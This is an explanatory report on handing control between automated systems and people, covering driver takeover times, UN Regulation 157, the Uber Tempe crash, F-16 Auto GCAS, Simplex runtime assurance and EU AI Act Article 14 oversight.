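Suppose that 95 out of 100 drivers take over in 2.5 seconds and the other five take 12.5 seconds. The average is 3 seconds, the same as if all 100 had taken 3 seconds. If the car reaches an obstacle after 7 seconds, five drivers are late in the mixed group and none are late in the uniform one. A better warning sound might cut the fast drivers' time to 2 seconds and the average to about 2.5 seconds, but the same five drivers would still be late.

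Real takeover times have a similar distribution, with most drivers close together and a long tail of slow ones. The younger drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If their times follow a lognormal distribution, about 5 per cent would need more than 7 seconds to make their first conscious steering or braking input, and about 0.8 per cent would need more than 10 seconds, by which time the car is already allowed to stop.

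The 0.8 per cent is an extrapolation from a small experiment without much urgency, and some of those drivers would have responded faster if they had seen danger. It also leaves out drivers who are asleep or ill, since nobody in the experiment was. Manufacturers cannot solve the problem by allowing a few more seconds, because some drivers will never respond, so the minimum risk manoeuvre has to be safe enough for regular use.

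### From hands on the wheel to stable control

A driver's first deliberate input comes early in a takeover. Drivers usually put their hands on the wheel, make that input, then understand the traffic around them, and only later drive as steadily as before.

Studies in the review found that the time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready hardly changes with the traffic situation, which suggests that the movement is largely a reflex. A car that counts hands on the wheel as a completed takeover would therefore have almost no evidence of whether the driver has seen a truck in the next lane. Gold and colleagues found that drivers given 7 seconds to take over began to act after about 3 seconds but still had low situation awareness.

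Drivers can take much longer to regain steady control. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off. Not every takeover needs 40 seconds of warning, because driving a little unsteadily in an empty lane is not very dangerous. The danger is much greater if the driver has to swerve around an obstacle in dense traffic during that time.

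United Nations rules partly reflect this difference. If a driver responds to a request just by taking hold of the wheel, the system may switch off once it has confirmed that they are attentive, for instance because they are looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors. This is better than relying on the hands alone, but a driver can look at the road without yet understanding what is happening on it. After the handover, the car must not switch automatically to another function that keeps steering or controlling the speed. It may reduce its steering support gradually, which should help the driver through the first unsteady seconds.

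### A time budget that adapts to the driver

Driving researchers call the time available the time budget. Most experiments have used a fixed one, often 7 seconds. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, propose giving each driver a different one:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre after the driver starts controlling the car. The researchers suggest 6.35 seconds for drivers predicted to respond within 3 seconds and 5.30 seconds for slower ones. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 2 seconds would therefore get 8.35 seconds in total, and one predicted to take 5 seconds would get 10.30. The buffer does not grow with the takeover time, since they found no sign that slower drivers wanted a longer one.

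The figures come from an experiment with 57 people in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The simulated car drove at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway while the participants did a memory task, in which they watched a blue box move around a screen and, in the harder versions, pressed a button when it returned to where it had been one or two steps earlier. Between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation started, three beeps and a message signalled them to take over. A crash blocked the lane 7 seconds ahead, so they had to pass it in the left lane. Each person did this nine times, with different combinations of traffic and memory task.

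Nobody crashed. In denser traffic, drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and felt less safe. A harder memory task also made them feel less safe and brought them closer to the obstacle, but it did not significantly change their braking or steering. After each run, they moved a slider to show how much more or less time they would have liked. They generally wanted more than 7 seconds.

The researchers conclude that buffers of 5 to 6 seconds work best and that longer ones add little. The experiment supports this only weakly, because it did not vary the buffer directly. Every takeover request came 7 seconds before the obstacle, and the buffer was the time left after the driver responded, so a driver who responded in 1.5 seconds had a buffer of 5.5 seconds. The result could therefore mean that the drivers who react fastest also drive best. The experiment also could not show the effect of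 buffers of 7 seconds or more, because none could be that long.

The drivers' stated wishes are better evidence for the proposed numbers. Measured against these wishes, the researchers' rule had an average error 13 per cent smaller than that of a fixed 7 seconds. However, most participants had asked for more than 7 seconds, so a fixed budget of 8 or 9 seconds would probably also have had a smaller error. The rule also drops oddly from 9.35 seconds for a driver with a predicted takeover time of 3 seconds to 8.4 seconds for one with a predicted time of 3.1. A straight line that the researchers fitted to the same data, 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14, avoids this drop and gives these drivers about 8.7 and 8.8 seconds.

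No participant drove with an adaptive budget, so its effect on safety is unknown. An adaptive budget also requires the car to predict the takeover time before it issues the request, and that prediction can be wrong. Poor light or an obstructed view can mislead the camera that watches the driver's eyes, and a profile based on past takeovers does not show that the driver slept badly last night. If the car predicts 2 seconds for someone who has dozed off and needs 9, the budget of 8.35 seconds runs out before that person begins to steer. The prediction is least reliable for drivers who are unusual or in an unusual state, the people an adaptive budget is meant to protect.

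Even a good prediction is useless if the car detects the problem too late. A budget of 10.3 seconds at 130 km/h requires the car to detect the problem 372 metres away, but a truck may lose its load closer than that. For planned events, Regulation 157 already requires more time than the adaptive rule would give. At 130 km/h, ten seconds of warning and nine seconds of braking total 19 seconds. The proposal therefore seems most useful for events that the car can detect early but that are not on its map, such as a patch of fog or roadworks with signs far ahead.

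### The cost of warning too early

Liang and colleagues argue in their review that a takeover request can come too early as well as too late. They describe an inverted U, in which results improve as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time and then slowly get worse. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm because they look up and see nothing wrong. In one experiment with a two-stage warning, people gave more attention to their other task when the stages were 9 seconds apart than when they were 7 seconds apart.

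The evidence is weaker for the downward part of the curve than for the upward part. Wan and Wu (2018) tested time budgets from 3 to 60 seconds, considered 10 seconds acceptable, and found that longer budgets did not significantly improve safety. This suggests that longer budgets add little, but it does not show that they do harm. Yin and Pan (2020) found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. The review presents the curve as a qualitative proposal that researchers still have to measure, and part of its decline reflects inefficiency and discomfort rather than crashes.

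RTE's grid agents faced the same trade-off between early and late warnings. In a car, a request that comes too early interrupts the driver's film, but one that comes too late can kill the driver, so a longer warning is better when the driver will certainly be needed. For uncertain events, such as a possible patch of fog, one compromise is to give an early notice that requires no action, followed by the actual request. This gives the driver time to finish a sentence and look at the traffic before having to act.

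### When stopping in the lane is safe

Regulation 157 at first allowed these systems only at speeds up to 60 km/h, which limited them mainly to traffic jams. A car that stops in its lane in a jam is a nuisance, but it is much less dangerous than one that stops on a fast motorway, because the drivers behind are moving slowly and expect to brake.

A driver who takes 2 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 53 metres to stop from 60 km/h and about 146 metres from 120 km/h. On a straight, clear road, a driver approaching a stopped car from behind can see its hazard lights from much further away. But if the driver is following a truck that changes lanes and reveals the stopped car 100 metres ahead, they can stop in time from 60 km/h, but from 120 km/h they hit the car at about 91 km/h.

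Two crashes in the United States show how such a stop can end, although they involved driver assistance, not conditional automation. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes both. On the evening of 6 October 2025, a truck clipped a Tesla Model 3 that was stationary in the centre lane of a motorway in Seminole County, Florida, and pushed it into a second truck, killing the Tesla's 43-year-old driver. Shortly after 3 a.m. on 31 October, a pickup truck ran into the back of another Model 3 that had stopped on a motorway in Mesa, Arizona. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the Tesla's driver also died.

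Tesla confirmed in its reports to the US safety regulator that a driver assistance system was engaged in both cars and that their speed was zero. The company blacked out the descriptions of the crashes and the software versions as confidential business information, so the public can't tell why the cars stopped. Autopilot can stop a car in its lane when the driver ignores repeated warnings, but a driver's own action or a software error could also explain these stops. Two cases also don't show how often such stops end in a crash, since stops without a crash rarely make the news.

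The drivers of these cars were supposed to watch the road throughout. United Nations Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance, classifies systems that require this as level 2. The crashes are therefore not failures of a level 3 takeover, but they are relevant because the danger to a stationary car comes from the traffic behind it, whatever kind of automation stopped it.

Whether a car should stop in its lane depends largely on why it is stopping. If the driver does not respond but the sensors, steering and brakes all work, it is better for the car to slow down, move to the hard shoulder and stop there. The regulation sets the earliest start of this manoeuvre at ten seconds after the takeover request but sets no deadline, so a fully working car could drive on for a while to reach a safer place, provided it can still handle the road ahead. If the car has lost the sensors that cover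 the next lane, changing lanes could cause a collision, and stopping where it is may be the least bad choice. Stopping in the lane is also right when the lane ahead is blocked.

If the driver is unconscious, stopping on the hard shoulder does not end the emergency. The system switches itself off, and nobody in the car may be able to call for help. Robotaxi companies have remote staff who can call for help, but cars under Regulation 157 rely on the person in the driving seat.

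### Who is responsible during the transition in Britain

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, responsibility depends on whether an approved system is driving. While it is, the person in the driving seat is called the user-in-charge and cannot be guilty of offences arising from how the car drives, such as speeding or careless driving. The company that obtained approval for the system answers to the regulator for how it drives. The user-in-charge remains responsible for other things, such as insurance and making sure children wear seat belts.

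A transition demand starts a fixed transition period. The immunity lasts until the person takes control or the period ends, whichever comes first. Someone who slept through the warnings could then face prosecution as a driver. To gain approval, a system must make the demand clear and give the person enough time to prepare and take over. It must also keep driving safely and legally in the meantime, and deal safely with a person who never responds.

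The Act thus gives the user-in-charge a legal reason to use the whole ten seconds. A driver who takes the wheel after 3 seconds becomes responsible at once, when the experiments suggest that drivers understand the least about the traffic. Using the full period to look around keeps the immunity in place until it ends and leaves the driver better informed. That driver may still not drive competently, and one whose steering remains unsteady for half a minute is responsible for nearly all of that time.

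Compensation falls under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If a listed car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains the listing and names Regulation 157 as the technical standard for lane-keeping systems. The government announced in 2025 that it aimed to bring the whole 2024 Act into effect in the second half of 2027, so courts have not yet tested how it divides the blame for a bad takeover.

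### Few such cars on sale

By late 2026, the law allowed more automation than carmakers were selling. In February, only the BMW 7 Series and two Mercedes models, the S-Class and the EQS, offered level 3, and both companies were about to drop it, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. BMW had charged €6,000 for a system that worked at up to 60 km/h. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) had promised that drivers could do other things at those speeds. The Mercedes system, Drive Pilot, worked at up to 95 km/h and gave drivers ten seconds to take over.

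BMW cited low demand and limited benefit to customers. S&P Global (2026) adds that BMW's system regularly switched itself off, which disappointed buyers. Handing over control at every limit is cautious, but few people will pay thousands of euros for a system that lets them watch a film and keeps interrupting it.

Mercedes and BMW have both moved back to driver assistance. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that Mercedes replaced Drive Pilot with a system that can drive from door to door while the driver supervises. King (2026) tested the new system in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* and repeats the label "Level 2++", which still means level 2. The system does more of the driving than Drive Pilot did but never lets the driver look away. This avoids the ten-second takeover,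 but drivers must keep watching a system that rarely needs their intervention. Bainbridge had argued that people could not do this for long.

China is moving in the other direction, though slowly. It gave its first conditional approvals for level 3 cars in December 2025 and was working on a second batch in October 2026, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). Private buyers cannot get the first two models, from Changan and BAIC, according to Sina Auto's *工信部公布首批L3级自动驾驶车型准入许可，两款车暂不面向个人销售* (2026). Designated companies run them on selected roads, at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and 80 km/h in Beijing.

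China has also published a mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 systems, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). In December 2026, BYD had a permit to test level 3 driving at 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). At that speed, a car travels 333 metres in the ten seconds a driver may take to respond.

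## When there is no time to hand over: the Tempe crash and automatic ground-collision avoidance

UN Regulation 157 requires the car itself to respond to an imminent collision. In 2018 the ride-hailing company Uber was testing cars whose software relied on the person in the driving seat to handle the worst emergencies, and one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. By contrast, some US fighter aircraft have since 2014 had a computer that takes control from the pilot just before a crash into the ground becomes unavoidable, flies the aircraft clear and gives control back.

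### Tempe: from detection to impact in 5.6 seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Uber's test car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself along a city road at about 45 mph. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The operator, who was supposed to supervise the car, was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

The first two columns of the table summarise data from the NTSB's 2019 report. The last column, calculated from the recorded speeds and distances, shows how hard the car would have had to brake from each moment to stop before reaching the woman, if the brakes had acted at once.

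| Seconds before impact | State of the software | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects a "vehicle" outside the car's path | 1.8 |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects an unknown object, which the software treats as stationary | 2.0 |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | 2.5 |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, driving along the next lane | 2.7 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | 2.8 to 3.9 |
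| 2.6 | Bicycle, at first stationary, then riding along the next lane | 4.1 |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it | 6.8 |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins | 8.4 |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | impossible |
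| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel | impossible |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software could not predict where she was going. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions and so could not calculate its direction of movement. It then treated the object as either stationary or following its lane. The software was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. As a result, although the woman was walking steadily across the road, the software did not predict that she was likely to enter the car's lane until it was almost too late.

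For most of this time, moderate braking would have been enough. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reports that Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through newer software that kept each object's earlier positions. According to Uber, this version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber was testing the software on a crash it had already studied, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other pedestrians.

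### A second of deliberate delay

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³ (a rate called jerk). In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but she received no alert to do so.

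If the danger remained after the delay, the software braked up to its limits, but only if this could still prevent the collision. If it could not, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

Uber wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. This was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for no reason can be hit from behind. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in the previous year and a half, although the NTSB does not say how many of those crashes followed hard braking.

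In Tempe, however, the delay used up about 19 of the last 22 metres. Police tests found that the car could brake at an average of 9.0 m/s² on that road, slightly more than the 8.4 m/s² it needed to stop in time when the delay began. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably not have stopped in time even without the delay. But it would have arrived later and much more slowly, giving the woman, who was still walking, more time to cross.

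Removing the delay alone would not have achieved this. At the permitted jerk of 5 m/s³, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds left. By a rough calculation, braking within these limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to the low thirties. Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which would have brought the speed down to the low twenties.

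The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, but drivers in simulators take almost three seconds on average to respond to a takeover request. Even an alert at the start of the delay would have come too late for most people.

### The operator's inattention and Uber's reliance on her

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond, which the investigators thought was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

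An attentive operator might well have saved the woman's life, but the design was unsafe because it relied on constant attention. Uber knew that pedestrians crossed in the middle of the block and trained operators for this. Its software gave the operator no useful warning, so she had to notice the danger herself, on a route she had completed 73 times in self-driving mode. If hazards appear regardless of where an operator is looking, someone who looks away a third of the time will miss the start of about a third of them.

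About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Reviews between April 2017 and February 2018 still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, so Uber had evidence that operators were not always watching the road. The NTSB listed Uber's poor oversight and risk assessment among the contributing causes.

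Uber also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in closed-course tests by Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, the same model stopped short of a dummy or slowed considerably.

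After the crash, Uber changed the radar frequencies and kept Volvo's braking switched on. It also removed the delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision and put a second operator back in the car. It reported no increase in false alarms, but its cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph.

### A fighter aircraft that pulls up by itself

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A pull-up warning sounded in the cockpit, and his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. As the instructor called for the third time, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical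 Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce the method behind the system.

Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery. In every recovery, the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The computer compares the predicted path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer. The pilot can fly as low or as steeply as he likes until the path touches the buffer, at which point the computer starts the recovery. According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, it returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is on a safe path.

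To decide how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before the recovery would just scrape the ground. They concluded that an automatic recovery would not disturb an alert pilot if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. At 400 knots, an aircraft flies about 310 metres in that time.

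The designers gave the system three aims in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order, with collision prevention last, was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, turn the system off or select smaller buffers for low flying. The system also stays inactive during landings and aerial refuelling.

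Both Uber and the Air Force delayed automatic action because they feared false alarms. Auto GCAS waits only while its recovery would still work, then carries it out in full. Uber's software waited after detecting the emergency, when every tenth of a second of delay made a collision harder to avoid.

Auto GCAS also has an easier task than a self-driving car. Terrain is mapped and doesn't move, and the sky above it is usually empty. A car has to predict what people will do, and braking hard may endanger the people behind it.

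In tests that ended in 2010, the system carried out 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Airman Magazine. That record is still compatible with a failure rate of about one in 560. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots on its page *Auto GCAS*. Around 2016, the Air Force expected the system to save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining years of service.

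Counting each of these events as a rescue means judging that the pilot would not have recovered alone. That is fairly certain in the 2016 case, but even there the instructor had to watch the recording to learn whether the student or the computer had pulled the aircraft up.

### When the simple controller must take over

Engineers call this method runtime assurance. A common form is the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller with a simple one, as Cardenas proposed for systems under attack. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that a monitor selects which of the two is in control. In an F-16 with Auto GCAS, the pilot takes the place of the complex controller.

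With this design, engineers have to verify only the monitor and the simple controller. They can then replace the complex controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can fully check, without repeating the proof.

The monitor must check whether the system can still be kept safe, not just whether it is safe now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. The recoverable set contains only the states from which the simple controller can still prevent harm. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) likewise requires the backup to start before the system leaves its safe region.

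For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the recoverable set is easy to calculate. If d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and b the braking the car can achieve, the car can still stop when

d ≥ v²/(2b)

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and with braking of 7 m/s², this distance is 28.6 metres. A real monitor has to switch earlier, because it checks only at intervals and the brakes need time to act. Meanwhile the complex controller might even accelerate. Let T be the time until the brakes would act if the monitor waited for its next check, and a the car's strongest acceleration. The monitor must switch now if

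d < vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to act, and the car can accelerate at 3 m/s². Then T is 0.3 seconds, and the switching distance is 6.1 + 31.2 = 37.3 metres.

A designer who wants an extra second to rule out false alarms can include it in T, which increases the switching distance to about 69 metres. Uber's software began its one-second delay with 22 metres left, when the car already needed almost 27 metres to stop at the maximum braking the software allowed.

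A formula like this would be too complicated for an aircraft over mountains, so Auto GCAS simulates the recovery during flight. Hobbs and colleagues point out that such simulations become less accurate the further ahead they predict.

### Faults outside the recoverable set

A hazard can appear so late that the system is already outside the recoverable set. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 20 metres ahead of the car in the example, the proof no longer guarantees anything. Hard braking would still reduce the impact speed from 72 to about 48 km/h, removing more than half of the car's kinetic energy. The backup controller should therefore keep acting after the guarantee is lost, which Uber's original design failed to do.

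The proof can also rest on a wrong assumption. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it will hit the obstacle at about 42 km/h even if the monitor switches at 37.3 metres. The designer could assume the lower figure, but the switching distance would then grow to about 61 metres, and on dry roads the car would often brake for obstacles that the main controller could have handled.

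A worse problem arises when the monitor and the complex controller share a fault. The formula needs the distance to the obstacle, and for most of the last 5.6 seconds in Tempe, Uber's software predicted no obstacle in the car's lane. A monitor that relied on the same prediction would not have switched either. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicate computers remain vulnerable to shared design faults, which are common in learned components. It extends the Simplex method to perception, with the safe and complex parts working together to detect objects. In Tempe, Volvo's separate system could have provided some independence if Uber had left it on.

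Auto GCAS does not attempt a recovery when it detects a failure in equipment it depends on. It also stays inactive if the aircraft is flying too slowly or its angle of attack is too high, so it would not rescue an aircraft from a deep stall like that of Air France 447. In these conditions the pilot is again the only protection, and needs to know this before the aircraft nears the ground. The requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list include telling the pilot when the aircraft is too slow for an automatic recovery.

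### How the machine gives control back

If the monitor returned control as soon as the system re-entered the recoverable set, the complex controller might immediately move the system out of the set again. The two controllers could then alternate several times a second, which wears out equipment and makes the ride unpleasant. Auto GCAS avoids this by continuing its recovery until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Other systems wait for a person to check what happened and reset them.

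*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) builds a margin into the rule. Its monitor calculates a number V(x), which is zero at the system's resting point and grows as the system moves away from it. The recoverable set is the region where V(x) ≤ c. The complex controller gets control back only when

V(x) ≤ αc, with α less than 1

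With α = 0.5, for instance, V has to fall to half its limit first. The design also has several backup controllers, and the complex controller may continue as long as at least one of them could still recover the system. This gives it more freedom than a single backup would.

Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) write in *Dynamic Simplex* that many Simplex designs never switch back once the safe controller has taken over. A car with such a design might drive slowly for the rest of its journey after a shower of rain. Their method uses a quick estimate of collision risk to decide when to switch to the safe controller, because that switch has to be fast. Once the safe controller is in charge, the computer has time to simulate many possible futures before switching back.

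The method also subtracts a penalty for frequent switching, but only when deciding whether to switch back, because a penalty on the first switch could make a necessary rescue less likely. In a driving simulator, the method led to fewer collisions and better performance than the alternatives the researchers tested.

Even a safe recovery can leave a vehicle unable to finish its journey. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most monitors check only for immediate dangers such as collisions. It proposes also checking whether a command would still let the vehicle reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget.

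The person may also not be ready to take back control. A pilot who loses consciousness may still be unconscious when Auto GCAS has finished. If the aircraft then descends again, the system has to rescue it a second time.

### When the last action rests on false data

The main objection to letting a machine act in the last seconds is that its data may be wrong, and the strongest evidence for this is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down to prevent a stall. Chen and Shin (2026), in *Design of Safer Control for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor and had priority over the pilots. In October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots tried to counter it but could not fully disable it in time, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

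The harm a false reading can do depends on the action it triggers. A false recovery by Auto GCAS usually ends with the aircraft climbing, which is a nuisance but seldom a danger. A false reading led MCAS to push a healthy aircraft towards the ground repeatedly. Designers should therefore ask what an automatic action would do if its trigger were false, and demand much better evidence for any action that could itself cause a crash.

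Auto GCAS could also roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground if it had the wrong data about which way was up. To prevent this, its software checks for failed components. Hobbs and colleagues describe two checks of this kind: watching for regular signals that show each component is working, and rejecting readings outside a reasonable range. These checks suit ordinary faults better than attacks, since an intruder can send false readings that look normal.

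Boeing's revised MCAS compares two sensors and activates only once, so the pilots can overcome it. If the sensors disagree, the software cannot identify which one is wrong, so it has to leave the problem to the pilots.

### When the machine should refuse a human command

Chen and Shin object that Boeing's change weakens the protection against human error. They cite Germanwings flight 9525, which a co-pilot deliberately flew into a mountain in 2015. His aircraft did not have MCAS, which could not have stopped him anyway because it was designed to prevent stalls. But they are right that a fixed rule always favouring either the machine or the person will sometimes fail, because both sensors and people can be wrong.

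Their alternative for cars, called CADCA, first compares the car's own measurements with each other and with data from nearby vehicles. If the data conflict, it identifies the faults or attacks that could explain the conflict and reconstructs the traffic situation for each explanation. It then estimates the risk of every command, human or automatic, in each situation and chooses one on a safety-first principle, while leaving the driver as much freedom as possible.

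Suppose a driver presses the accelerator while one sensor places a stopped truck 15 metres ahead and another places it 30 metres ahead. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s, accelerating would be dangerous in both cases, so the car can refuse the command without knowing which sensor is right. The decision would be harder if the second sensor showed an empty road, because braking would be sensible on a quiet street but less so with a lorry close behind.

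CADCA prevented incorrect control decisions in 98 per cent of more than 15,700 test cases involving rear-end collisions, the most common kind. It failed in roughly 300 cases, so a car would still need other protections.

A machine has good grounds to refuse a command if the command would cause serious harm under every plausible reading of the data, the machine has a safer option, and the person would have no time to correct the mistake. Pressing the accelerator just behind a stopped truck meets all three conditions. A pilot's order to descend usually does not, because the pilot may be preparing to land or avoiding another aircraft, and there is often time to ask.

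Regulation 157 allows the system to refuse in one case, when a driver tries to switch it off just before a collision. But Auto GCAS always lets the pilot interrupt. Hobbs and colleagues report that being able to turn the system off helped pilots trust it. However, a disoriented pilot can also cancel a recovery that would have saved him.

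## Laws and official guidance that require a human fallback

Auto GCAS allows the pilot to cancel a recovery, and the European Union's AI Act similarly requires companies to build certain AI systems so that people can overrule and stop them. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from seven countries recommended much the same for AI in industrial plants. Neither text sets a minimum time for a human takeover, although the UN sets one for cars and some nuclear regulators set one for control rooms.

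### What Article 14 requires

The Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes some of the AI in water, energy and traffic systems. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that develops such a system (the provider) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

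- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect faults and unexpected behaviour
- (b) remain aware of their own possible automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

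Clause (a) includes the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge thought people could not keep up for long. Clause (b) requires only awareness of automation bias. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions could not prevent this bias, so an operator might satisfy the clause and still follow a wrong diagnosis. Clause (c) demands more of designers. The misleading valve light at Three Mile Island would have been hard to defend under this clause if it had belonged to an AI system.

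Clause (e) is ambiguous for a physical plant. It requires the AI system to halt safely, but the danger comes from the process that the system controls. For example, switching off the software that runs a pump may leave a furnace burning with no water flowing through it. The stop is useful only if it brings the whole process to a safe state, which some processes do not have.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 requires only that a person can override the system, not that one is present. An operator on call at home might be enough for a water tower that holds two days' supply, but a process that can cause damage within minutes needs someone at the controls.

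*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) separates two often-confused roles. A person "in the loop" takes part in every decision, while a person "on the loop" doesn't but can intervene. Under the paper's interpretation, Article 14 requires a person on the loop. Someone who approves every action but lacks the time or knowledge to refuse one is in the loop but doesn't provide real oversight.

Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. VDE, a German electrical engineering association, lists a further duty to suspend the system if risks or malfunctions arise. Operators need both competence and authority. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to cut off customers but did not understand the danger. An operator who does understand the danger may still lose vital minutes asking a manager for permission.

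### Which systems the Act covers, and from when

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026 through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which changed the dates as follows:

| AI system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Safety component in the infrastructure listed in the Act | From 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk part of certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
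| High-risk system already in use before its date | Only after a significant change to its design |
| The same, but intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Part of a car, an aircraft or a factory machine | Not directly; the product's own safety laws apply |

A private company that installs an AI controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 14, as long as nobody changes the design significantly.

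The infrastructure on the list is critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 narrow this category to safety components used by organisations that the government has designated as critical entities. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at a large, designated utility but not at a small, undesignated one.

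The draft's examples include AI that detects anomalies in grid data to monitor stability, and AI that measures water pressure. They exclude AI that only forecasts electricity demand or only monitors a grid's computer network for intrusions. The last exclusion matters for handovers because an intrusion detector may send the same takeover request as a stability monitor, and an operator can misunderstand either.

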